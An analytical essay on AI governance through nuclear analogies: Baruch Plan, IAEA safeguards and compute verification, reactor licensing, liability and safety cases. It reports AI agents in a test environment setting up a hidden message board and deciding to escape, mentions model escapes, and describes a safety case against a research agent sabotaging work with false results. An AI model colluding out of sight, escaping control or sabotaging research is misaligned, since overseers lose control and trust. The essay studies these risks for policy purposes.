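The political scientist Rebecca Gibbons (2026) makes a different kind of criticism in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, a September essay in War on the Rocks. She looks at who commands the technology, how safely they hold it, and how the name "Manhattan Project" affects the debate.

Gibbons finds the comparison with command of nuclear weapons useful up to a point. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and a handful of executives can decide to release a model that might eventually help someone harm millions. She quotes a former colleague of Altman's, from a New Yorker profile, who didn't think he should "have his finger on the button". But voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an unlawful order, while AI executives answer to investors. Gibbons concludes that only oversight and regulation covering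 every company will be enough.

She is persuasive about the executives, but hers is an argument for regulation, and it doesn't carry over to a government-run project. The checks she lists did very little in the Manhattan Project, since Congress can't impeach anyone over a decision it doesn't know about. In her own example, Anthropic lost its contract with the Pentagon after it held out over the use of its models in lethal autonomous weapons and surveillance. The department then designated the company a "supply chain risk", which the courts called unlawful. If the models had been in government custody, there would have been no company to refuse, and probably no court case.

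Gibbons discusses safety in terms of "surety", the military term for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under positive control. Armies guard their warheads and build in devices against unauthorised use, whereas AI companies make money by spreading their product quickly. If advanced models are as dangerous as some experts claim, she argues, they deserve the same surety as warheads, and she doubts that anyone can provide it. As evidence, she cites the Hugging Face break-in of July, in which OpenAI's agents set up an unsanctioned message board inside a sealed test environment, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and worked out that they needed to leave. AI systems would therefore have to be kept from escaping, as well as protected against theft and accidents as warheads are. In the near term she asks for stricter test environments, and she thinks public safety may require delaying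 the release of more capable models and tightly limiting AI that improves itself.

Gibbons wants to give the US government space and time to deal with the dangers of advanced AI, but the name "Manhattan Project" suggests a country with no time. In discussing the name, she goes back to the letter of August 1939, which Einstein signed because he feared a German bomb. He said in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail, and late in life he called the letter his biggest regret.

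## International control of atomic energy: the Baruch Plan and the IAEA

At the start of 1946 the American government had a few atomic bombs and no settled policy for when other countries got them too. A State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants for a plan. The chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. Three members were executives of large companies, and the fifth was Oppenheimer, who taught the others the physics. After seven weeks they proposed that an international body should own the world's uranium mines and every plant that could make material for bombs.

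No such body was ever created. Instead, in 1957, governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which leaves mines and plants under national control and sends inspectors to check them. People who call for an "IAEA for AI" want to copy an arrangement much like one the consultants had considered and rejected.

### The Acheson-Lilienthal Report

Under most early proposals for controlling the bomb, countries would agree never to build atomic weapons, and international inspectors would look for violations. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) started from the same idea but unanimously abandoned it.

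A country preparing to generate electricity would do much the same things as a country preparing to build a bomb. Both would mine uranium, and both might concentrate the rare uranium-235 or make plutonium in reactors. An inspector could watch this work for years and see nothing illegal until the last steps. The report cites an estimate that it would take 300 inspectors to guard a single diffusion plant, a factory that separates uranium-235 by forcing gas through fine barriers. They would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, worked.

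The consultants worried even more about the people involved. Experts good enough for the job wouldn't want to spend their careers auditing and looking for bad faith. Inspectors who built nothing themselves would also fall behind the science, so they couldn't search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they didn't know. Each country would suspect the others of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat first.

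So the report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would do the dangerous work itself. An activity counted as dangerous if it solved one of three problems in making a weapon: getting the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of the right quality, or turning these into a bomb. The Authority alone would mine uranium, run the big plants and do research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could do the rest under licence. They could use radioactive tracers in medicine, run small research reactors, and even run some power reactors on "denatured" fuel, which contains an additive that makes it unsuitable for bombs. The report estimated that a country seizing the fuel from one of these reactors might need two or three years to make a few weapons from it.

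Ownership would make inspection much easier. If only the Authority may mine uranium, anyone else's mine is a violation, or in the report's phrase a "red light", whatever the uranium is for. And since the Authority's engineers would be designing reactors and looking for ore, they would be able to recognize new kinds of cheating.

The plan depended on the fact that uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction. The consultants admitted that their problem would have been vastly harder if atomic energy could come from clay or iron. They also expected the line between safe and dangerous work to move, and thought an agency would deserve confidence only if it could keep redrawing that line.

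### Baruch's additions

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan at the United Nations on 14 June 1946. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch kept the international authority and most of its powers. He loosened the ownership requirement to "managerial control or ownership" and warned that the public seemed to have overestimated denaturing as a safety measure.

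Baruch's main addition was punishment for violations. He listed five offences, including possessing a bomb, separating material for one and interfering with the Authority's work, and wanted the penalties to be as immediate and certain as possible. Under the UN Charter, any of the five great powers could veto a penalty, but Baruch said, "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements." He feared that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, which left little time for debate.

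Acheson and Lilienthal disliked this addition. A great power that had decided to break the treaty would be unlikely to submit to a vote, so punishing it would probably mean war under any voting rule. Time's *Faces to the Sun*, a report from that week, describes warm applause for the speech and private complaints from UN delegates that the veto clause was "unrealistic".

The other dispute was over whether disarmament or control should come first. Under Baruch's proposal, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the control system was working and the penalties were in place. According to the archive of the International Panel on Fissile Materials, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded on 19 June by proposing a treaty that would ban atomic weapons at once and make countries destroy their stocks within three months, with arrangements for control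 to follow. Neither side changed its position in the next six months, according to the Atomic Archive. On 31 December the UN commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan had failed by early 1947.

### Would a better offer have worked?

Some historians blame the plan's failure on its terms. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to foreign surveyors and give up its own programme. The United States would have kept its bombs until some later stage, and the knowledge of how to build them even after that. The US Navy's atomic bomb tests at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, which began two weeks after Baruch's speech, did not help the negotiations either.

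Other historians think Stalin would have refused any plan. He had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 and had Fuchs's description of the plutonium bomb. The Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that he and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

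The second view seems stronger. The Soviet government objected to much more than the loss of its veto, so dropping that clause would probably not have saved the plan, though it might have made the refusal more embarrassing. The offer also came late. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) lists seven proposals for international control, beginning with Niels Bohr's in July 1944. Bohr wanted the Western allies to approach Stalin before anyone had a working bomb. Baruch spoke at a bad time to ask either side to stop, because one already had the weapon and the other was three years from its first test.

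### The bargains of 1957 and 1970

The Soviet test of 1949 ended the American monopoly, and Britain tested a bomb in 1952. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed "Atoms for Peace" at the UN, a plan to help countries with civilian nuclear technology if they promised not to use it for weapons. He also wanted the nuclear powers to put uranium into a common bank, but they never contributed much.

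The IAEA began work in July 1957 with two tasks that can conflict. It promotes civilian nuclear energy, and it uses measurements and inspections, called safeguards, to check that its help doesn't serve a military purpose. At first, safeguards covered only the plants and materials that a country had agreed to submit, so an uninspected reactor could stand next to an inspected one. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, under an agreement that had no IAEA inspections.

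The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since March 1970, closed much of this gap with a broader bargain. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons, but they promised not to help others get them and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The other members agreed not to acquire the bomb and accepted safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return, the treaty guarantees them access to civilian nuclear technology. These terms are unequal, and countries without the bomb have complained ever since that the disarmament promise remains unfulfilled. Nearly every country has still joined, though India, Israel and Pakistan never signed, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

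### How safeguards work

The IAEA's purpose is to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material soon enough for other governments to act. For plutonium a significant quantity is 8 kg, roughly the amount for which the Agency can't rule out a bomb, allowing for waste in manufacture. (The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg.) For plutonium that is ready to use, the Agency aims to notice within about a month. The work goes in this order:

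1. **Declaration.** The state describes the layout of each nuclear plant, lists the material in it and reports later changes.
2. **Measurement.** Operators weigh and analyse material at fixed points in the plant. Inspectors repeat some of the measurements with radiation detectors and send samples to the IAEA's own laboratories near Vienna.
3. **Material balance.** About once a year the operator counts everything on site and compares the total with the books.
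4. **Seals and cameras.** Inspectors close containers and doors with seals that show tampering, so that they needn't measure the contents again, and cameras record what happens between visits.
5. **Inspection.** Inspectors visit, sometimes at short notice, and check a random selection of items against the records.
6. **Referral.** If the state can't explain a discrepancy, the IAEA's board of 35 countries can find it in breach and report it to the UN Security Council, where the five great powers still have the veto that Baruch wanted to remove.

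The third step uses a simple formula:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A plant might start the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receive 800 kg, ship 790 kg and find 102 kg at the end. The formula gives 100 + 800 − 790 − 102 = 8 kg missing, which is enough for a bomb. If the plant can measure its receipts only to within 1%, the error on 800 kg could be as large as 8 kg and explain the whole gap. A thief could also take 8 kg and have the loss pass as measurement error.

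Detecting a theft is harder than this suggests. Suppose that 8 kg is the standard deviation of the error, and that errors are normally distributed. To raise false alarms in only 5% of honest years, inspectors must ignore any gap below 1.64 × 8, or about 13 kg. For a theft to have a 95% chance of exceeding that threshold, it must be another 13 kg larger. Inspectors can therefore reliably detect only losses of at least about 26 kg, which is more than three significant quantities. At a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year, the smallest loss they could reliably detect would be ten times as large.

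A plant can come up short on nuclear material even when nobody has diverted any. In 2003 Japan disclosed that its Tokai plant, which extracts plutonium from used fuel, could not account for 206 kg of plutonium after about 25 years of operation, roughly 3% of what it should have produced. Officials later attributed most of the gap to plutonium in the waste and to radioactive decay. Better instruments and more frequent material balances help, but safeguards at large plants depend heavily on seals, cameras and inspectors. Most power reactors are much easier to monitor because inspectors can count their sealed fuel assemblies.

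### Iraq and North Korea

Iraq belonged to the NPT, and until 1991 IAEA inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha and found the declared material in place. After the Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had gone on at Tuwaitha, in buildings that earlier inspectors had never entered. One of Iraq's methods used huge electromagnets, as Oak Ridge had in the 1940s, and most Western experts had thought it obsolete. The consultants of 1946 had worried that inspectors would not know about the method a cheat was using, but the IAEA's inspectors knew about electromagnetic enrichment, and their task was to audit what Iraq had declared.

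In response, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors more information, access to undeclared places, and the right to take dust samples that can reveal traces of enrichment. Countries have to accept it separately, and some haven't.

IAEA inspectors found evidence that North Korea had understated its plutonium production, but governments failed to stop it from building a bomb. In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion. Laboratory analysis of samples indicated that it had done so several times, and so probably had a larger hidden stock. The IAEA asked to see two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. In April 1993 the IAEA's board referred the case to the Security Council, which asked North Korea to reconsider. An agreement with the United States froze the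 plutonium programme from 1994 until the agreement collapsed in 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, and it tested a bomb in October 2006.

Sources differ on how much credit the regime deserves for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, says that it has held the number of nuclear-armed states to nine. President Kennedy had warned in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 within a decade. The Foreign Affairs essay of September 2026, in the Russian version that Minval published, gives more of the credit to other causes. South Korea and Taiwan stopped pursuing nuclear weapons under heavy American pressure, Sweden and Switzerland because of the cost, and Argentina and Brazil after they became democracies. South Africa dismantled its six warheads as apartheid ended. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were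 determined enough to acquire the bomb.

The essay is right that inspectors rarely stop a determined government, but it goes too far in crediting Israeli air strikes with destroying Iraq's nuclear programme. The 1981 strike destroyed a reactor, and Iraq then built its enrichment programme in secret. Pressure also works better with evidence, and the IAEA's samples provided that evidence on North Korea more than ten years before the country tested a bomb.

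### The "IAEA for AI" since 2023

In May 2023 OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts". They proposed that an international authority oversee any project above a certain level of capability or compute, with the power to inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards, and restrict the systems' use. They suggested tracking compute and energy use, and asked companies to begin voluntarily. They also wanted the agency to focus on existential risk and let individual countries decide questions such as what an AI may say.

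*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) notes that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed an equivalent of the IAEA for AI. In 2024 a UN advisory body considered an international AI agency but decided not to recommend one yet. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, cited the IAEA as a guide in a 2025 interview, according to AI Frontiers. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which the National Institute for Public Policy sees as a rival to the British and American institutes that test frontier models. China's proposal concerned cooperation, technology sharing and governance frameworks rather than inspectors with a right of entry.

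By 2026 Ro Khanna, a Silicon Valley congressman who hopes to be the Democratic candidate for president, had called for an AI treaty with inspections, according to Rim Country Gazette's *The Nuclear Threat Is Roaring Back, Thanks to Donald Trump* (2026). He modeled it on the arms deals between Washington and Moscow, in which two rivals limit their own arsenals. The NPT instead allows only some countries to have nuclear weapons. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has proposed an AI treaty closer to the NPT, under which only states with good enough domestic regulation could have powerful chips. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on the analogy.

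### Chips in place of plutonium

Each step of the IAEA's work has a rough equivalent in AI.

| Step | Nuclear safeguards | AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Plant designs and stocks of material | Data centres, chips and large training runs |
| Measurement | Weighing, sampling and radiation detectors | Power readings and records of the chips' calculations |
| Material balance | Plutonium received, shipped and in stock | Chips bought, installed, resold and scrapped |
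| Seals | Seals on containers, cameras | Chips and cabinets that show tampering |
| Inspection | Visits to check items and take samples | Visits to count chips and repeat parts of a training run |
| Referral | IAEA board, then the Security Council | No equivalent body yet |

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives the most detailed recent account of how this might work. It describes a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China must each declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute. Laboratories, cloud companies and the operators of large clusters would keep records that would reveal any tampering. A joint secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and could ask for access if something looked wrong. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and what would follow.

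This agreement would only give warning, without limiting what either side could build. Daley thinks both sides might want such an agreement if they expect the race to go on and neither expects a small lead to last. A government that believed a lead could give it permanent dominance would have little reason to warn its rival.

The material balance works quite well for chips because an inspector can count them individually, more like sealed fuel assemblies than plutonium in solution. But even a small percentage of missing chips matters. Berg and Ho's projection for the United States at the end of 2027 was about 27 million H100 equivalents, and 1% of that is 270,000 chips. At roughly 10^15 operations a second each, running for 100 days at 40% of capacity, those chips could do about 9 × 10^26 FLOP, nine times the threshold in the House's FRONTIER Act. Smuggling far less than 1% of the stock would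 still matter, and AI Frontiers points to reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China.

Counting chips doesn't reveal what they are used for, because the same data centre can train a new model one week and answer customers' questions the next. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights they hold. A developer would later hand over a record of its training run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of the run to see whether they got the same fingerprints. By checking enough chips at random, inspectors could probably catch a very large undeclared run. Daley describes a related approach, in which chips produce cryptographic evidence of how they have been used without disclosing the training process.

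Model weights are the hardest part because the formula can't detect their theft. Stealing plutonium from a plant reduces the closing stock, but someone who copies a file of weights leaves the original in place. Opening stock, receipts, shipments and closing stock all stay the same, so the balance still comes to zero. Inspectors could check how well a company guards its weights, but they couldn't show by counting that no copy exists elsewhere.

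The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb is roughly fixed, but the amount of compute needed for a dangerous AI system falls as methods improve. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods were halving the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a system that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 10^25 in a little over two years. The rate is uncertain, but a compute threshold in a treaty would need revising far more often than the IAEA's 8 kg threshold for plutonium.

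Daley's main worry is secrecy. Records detailed enough to reassure a rival may also reveal valuable information about how a laboratory trains its models. If the parties obscure details in the records to protect secrets, doubts will remain, and domestic opponents can cite those doubts to demand more intrusive checks. Better AI tools for analysing the records would detect more cheating but also extract more secrets.

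His example is from 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests. The United States wanted seven, because instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, rather than scientific calculations. The countries never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

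### Two objections to the model

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue in AI Frontiers that an "IAEA for AI" would be modeled on the wrong technology. The nuclear regime, they write, is essentially an export cartel, which works because a bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium and a group of countries can withhold them. AI has no equivalent, though chips come closest, since one Taiwanese company makes most of the advanced ones with machines from a single Dutch supplier. But they think China can eventually copy both the chips and the machines, and that cheaper methods and freely available models will reduce the need for the best chips. They would rather strengthen bodies that set standards for particular uses, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

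They are right about the long run, and the shrinking compute requirement supports them. Their argument is weaker for the next few years. A bottleneck at one chipmaker is much narrower than the supply of uranium, which many countries mine. Standards for aircraft or bank loans also wouldn't cover an unreleased prototype like the one in the Hugging Face break-in. (Monitoring compute wouldn't have stopped that either. OpenAI could have declared the training run correctly and still tested the model badly.)

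Klyman and Piliero accept that AI models, like bombs, depend on scarce physical inputs. But they argue that nuclear technology has a sharp line between civil and military work, whereas the same AI model can help a chemist design a medicine or a terrorist make a nerve agent. They are right about AI, but the nuclear line is much less sharp than they say. They say extracting plutonium from used fuel has no peaceful purpose, yet France and Japan do it to make fuel for power stations. This overlap between civil and military work is why the consultants of 1946 abandoned the idea of relying on inspection alone.

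Klyman and Piliero recommend agreements on behaviour. China and the United States promised in 2015 not to steal intellectual property by hacking. The Cold War agreement on incidents at sea required the American and Soviet navies to warn each other of dangerous manoeuvres, and Klyman and Piliero would adapt it to AI accidents and large training runs. They also suggest sharing safety technology, as the Americans did with the electronic locks on nuclear weapons. Their other model, the Biological Weapons Convention, shows how rules without inspectors can fail. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then ran an enormous secret biological weapons programme.

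### Beginning without trust

The Foreign Affairs essay also objects on political grounds that Hiroshima and Nagasaki turned fear of the bomb into action, while AI has had no comparable disaster. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian summary of the essay, explains that AI models' recent escapes from test environments alarmed Washington but are remote from most people's lives and have not caused large-scale harm. The essay argues that such incidents are unlikely to sustain political support for long-term oversight. CISAC's *Today's AI Threat* argues that AI is less like a nuclear war than a nuclear winter, a slow and complicated disruption of global systems, which would make a single disaster like Hiroshima even less likely.

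Public fear didn't produce the IAEA quickly. The bombings led to the Baruch Plan, which failed within months, and the Agency opened 12 years after Hiroshima. Mutual trust can't explain the Agency's creation either. Delegates approved its statute on 23 October 1956, the day an uprising began in Hungary that Soviet troops crushed within weeks. The NPT opened for signature in July 1968, a month before the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia.

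Verification was also poor at first. The IAEA's first safeguards rules, from 1961, covered only small reactors, and the NPT came into force before the Agency had worked out how to inspect everything the treaty required. Governments improved the system after failures, above all the one in Iraq. Supporters of an AI agency can fairly say that critics are asking for a finished system from the start, which nuclear arms control never had.

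The reply assumes that the world has time to learn. In a paper on international security, OpenAI says the closest precedent for AI may be the early Cold War, and that getting through it took decades of work and a great degree of luck, with harrowing close calls along the way. The IAEA was 34 years old when Iraq's secret programme was discovered, and Iraq still had no bomb. If AI develops faster than that, a weak first agreement might be out of date before anyone could repair it.

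LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that governing AI at home is more urgent than designing international frameworks. The IAEA's methods support this argument, because its inspectors mostly check accounts that each country keeps under its own law, so they have little to check in a country without such accounts. The European Union has made a start with its AI Act, which requires developers to notify the Commission when a model's training passes 10^25 FLOP. Federal law in the United States, where most of the leading developers are, has no such requirement.

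## Government licensing of nuclear power plants

In the United States, building or running a nuclear power reactor requires a federal license. People who want AI developers to get approval before they train or release a model often use this system as a template. Others blame it for making reactors so expensive that utilities stopped ordering them, and expect licensing to do similar damage to AI.

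The licensing system dates from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which let private companies build and own reactors if the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) licensed each one. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, reactors had been a government monopoly. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has been the licensing authority since 1975. The president nominates its five commissioners, and the Senate confirms them.

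### How a reactor gets its licence

Most American reactors needed a permit to build and then a licence to operate. The company first applied for the construction permit with a preliminary analysis of the site, the design and the accidents the plant would have to withstand. Government engineers questioned the analysis, a separate committee of experts reviewed it, and a licensing board held a public hearing. Once the plant was nearly finished, the company submitted a final analysis and applied for the operating licence. That licence lasts up to 40 years, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can renew it for 20 years at a time.

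Two-step licensing is risky for a company because the decision on whether the plant may operate comes after the company has spent nearly all the money. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion and never went into commercial service, because the county and the state refused to take part in an evacuation plan. Its owner agreed to give it up in 1989. That year, the NRC introduced a combined licence, which authorises both construction and operation. Before the company loads fuel, the NRC checks only that the finished plant meets the tests and criteria written into the licence. Two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia got the first combined licences in 2012.

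The NRC supervises a plant for as long as it runs. It normally stations at least two resident inspectors at each site, who have offices there and can go anywhere in the plant without notice. The NRC reassigns them after a few years so that they don't get too close to the staff. It can also change, suspend or revoke a licence. In March 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. To make an existing plant add equipment, the NRC usually has to show that the gain in safety is substantial and worth the cost.

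The power to shut down plants is useful only if the regulator is willing to use it. In late 2001 NRC staff drafted an order to close the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio so that workers could look for cracks, but the agency let the plant run until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, down to a thin inner lining. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had delayed largely to spare the owner the expense.

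### Barriers and fault trees

Reactor designers rely on defence in depth, the use of several barriers and backup systems so that no single failure can release radiation. Metal tubes enclose the fuel, a steel vessel and pipes hold the cooling water, and a thick concrete building surrounds them. In *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) credit a 1973 AEC study with introducing both defence in depth and "design-basis accidents", the accidents that a plant must withstand without harming people or the environment. The study did not estimate how likely such accidents were.

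The NRC's next big study, WASH-1400 (1975), used probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how likely the reactor core is to melt, how likely radiation is then to escape from the building, and how many people would fall ill or die. To estimate the chance of a meltdown, analysts draw a fault tree. They start with the failure they fear and work backwards to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. They add the probabilities of two faults if either is enough to cause the failure, which is accurate enough when both probabilities are small, and multiply them if both faults must happen.

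Suppose a plant loses outside power once every 20 years on average. It then needs one of two diesel generators to cool the core or, if both fail, a steam-driven pump.

- A generator fails if its engine doesn't start (0.015) or its fuel pump breaks (0.005), so the probability is 0.015 + 0.005 = 0.02.
- Both generators fail with a probability of 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004.
- The steam-driven pump fails with a probability of 0.05.
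- The core is therefore damaged at a rate of 0.05 × 0.0004 × 0.05 = 0.000001 a year, or once in a million years.

This assumes that the generators fail independently. If one generator failure in ten has a cause that disables both, such as a flood, the probability of losing both rises to about 0.0023, and core damage becomes nearly six times as likely. A tsunami disabled most of the generators at Fukushima in 2011. Verma and Williams (2025) point out in *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* that engineers had decided the height of the seawall and the position of the generators before construction began.

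WASH-1400 had serious gaps. Guerra and Khlaaf point to uncertain data on equipment reliability and to overlooked causes of accidents, such as earthquakes and ageing parts. The NRC moved away from the study in 1979 but kept the method, and it now aims for a core-damage rate below one in 10,000 per reactor per year. The method is probably better at finding weak points than at producing a trustworthy estimate of total risk. In the example, moving one of the two generators uphill would protect against a flood far better than adding a third beside them.

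### The safety case

British regulators put more of the burden on the company. An operator must present a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The operator starts with a claim, such as that the reactor will stay cool after an earthquake, splits it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. The regulator then looks for flaws in the argument. American applicants submit a similar safety analysis, but the NRC prescribes much more of what a plant must contain.

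A safety case can adapt to an unfamiliar design more easily than a list of rules can, but it can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that its safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger that destroyed the plane, because the people who wrote it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. AI companies would be tempted to make the same assumption, since they would be writing about products they had already spent billions on.

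### Why Congress split the AEC

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to develop nuclear power as well as regulate it, and the two duties conflicted. In 1965 an internal update of an earlier study estimated that the worst accident might kill as many as 45,000 people, but the AEC didn't release the update until 1973. At public hearings on emergency cooling systems in 1972 and 1973, some government experts testified that they doubted the systems would work and that their superiors had not wanted to hear these doubts.

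In the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, Congress gave regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and development to another agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy. The oil crisis was another reason for the split, since politicians wanted a single agency for energy research. People who design AI agencies usually conclude that whoever tests the models shouldn't also be responsible for the industry's success. Verma and Williams blame regulatory capture on too little organisational, financial and legal separation between regulators and promoters.

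American plans for AI mostly don't separate regulating the industry from promoting it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which would run the tests in OpenAI's plan, is part of the Department of Commerce, whose main purpose is to help American business. Anthropic's draft bill, summarised in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), would also put Commerce in charge. Still, separation doesn't guarantee a strict regulator. The NRC had been independent for more than 25 years when it gave the Davis-Besse plant extra time.

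### Compulsory insurance and a cap

In the 1950s, utilities did not want to build reactors without insurance, and insurers had no record of accidents from which to work out a price. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 dealt with this by limiting what the industry would have to pay. The scheme now works in three layers:

1. The operator buys $500 million of private insurance for each site.
2. If the damage is greater, every reactor owner in the country contributes up to about $166 million per reactor, in instalments of no more than about $25 million a year.
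3. With about 95 reactors in the pool, the two layers come to roughly $16 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress decides on any further compensation.

In return, operators give up most of their legal defences after a serious accident, so victims don't have to prove negligence. In 2024 Congress extended the Act for another 40 years.

The cap is low compared with the damage a severe accident could cause. Compensation for Fukushima has passed ¥11 trillion (more than $70 billion). Critics call the difference between the cap and the possible damage a hidden subsidy. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2008 that this subsidy was worth only about $600,000 per reactor per year. That estimate is small because it assumes large accidents are very rare, so it is only as reliable as the risk assessments behind it.

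Hatz found one work, by Cristian Trout (2024), that applies nuclear liability law to AI. Trout would make frontier developers liable for catastrophes without proof of fault, up to a limit, and make them buy insurance. The insurers would then have a reason to inspect the developers and charge careless ones more. The outline for a law that Amodei published on 30 November 2026 would instead keep companies liable under ordinary law for harm they cause, even if they had followed all the new safety rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

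Copying the cap would be hard to justify. Congress offered it to attract investors who were staying away, but four technology companies are spending more than $700 billion this year with no such protection. The pool is a better idea because it gives each company a financial interest in how carefully its competitors work. But with roughly five frontier developers, each would have to promise over $3 billion to match the nuclear total. The developers also use similar methods, so a flaw in one company's models might well appear in the others'.

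### AI licensing proposals since 2023

In May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities and be able to take the licence away. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework under which an independent body would license the most advanced general-purpose models. Congress didn't enact it. By May 2025 Altman had changed his position, telling another Senate committee that requiring government approval before releasing AI would be disastrous.

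OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint was consistent with this. CAISI would test models but could not block them. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, the AI policy writer Dean Ball approves of the plan because a civilian agency would do most of the testing in the open. He fears that secret testing could gradually become a licensing system that nobody had voted for.

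OpenAI has since asked for more. In September, Lehane (2026) announced in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company wanted mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do. On 30 November, a few hours after Amodei published his outline, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies should prove they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set level of capability. This sounds much like licensing, but, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) explains, Altman and Brockman did not specify who would enforce the limits.

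Their main metric would be perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that it is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. It would be an odd basis for a licence, since two companies could report different scores for equally dangerous models.

Anthropic's draft bill is narrower than licensing. Baker Botts explains that the Department of Commerce could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of this kind. The NRC has much more power, because a company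 can't run a reactor until it has made its case to the agency.

Amodei's November outline is closer to the nuclear system than his June proposal was, which focused on releases. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that he now wants companies to assess the risks of an advanced model before training it, before using it internally and before releasing it. This resembles the old requirement for both a construction permit and an operating licence, and it would cover prototypes like the one in the Hugging Face break-in. He also suggests waiting 60 to 90 days before letting a powerful new model help develop its successors. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait, according to InfoCom.

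Some lawmakers think permission is the wrong question. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban "superintelligent" AI.

### Safety cases at AI companies

Safety cases have spread faster among AI developers than licensing has among lawmakers. The British government's AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, took up the idea in 2024, and Anthropic published sketches of possible safety cases that year. Anthropic warned that a full case could run to hundreds of pages and that a mathematical guarantee of safety was "probably infeasible". It said that a safety case would ideally set an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

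*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines a safety case for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work, for example by producing false results. To prevent this, the company would train the agent through debates in which another very capable system points out flaws in its answers. The case then depends on four claims: that the agent has become good at the debate game, that being good at it means being mostly honest, that the agent won't become much less honest once in use, and that the company can tolerate an occasional error. The case depends most on the second claim, which still needs a lot of research, whereas the corresponding step in a reactor's safety case might be a measured property of steel.

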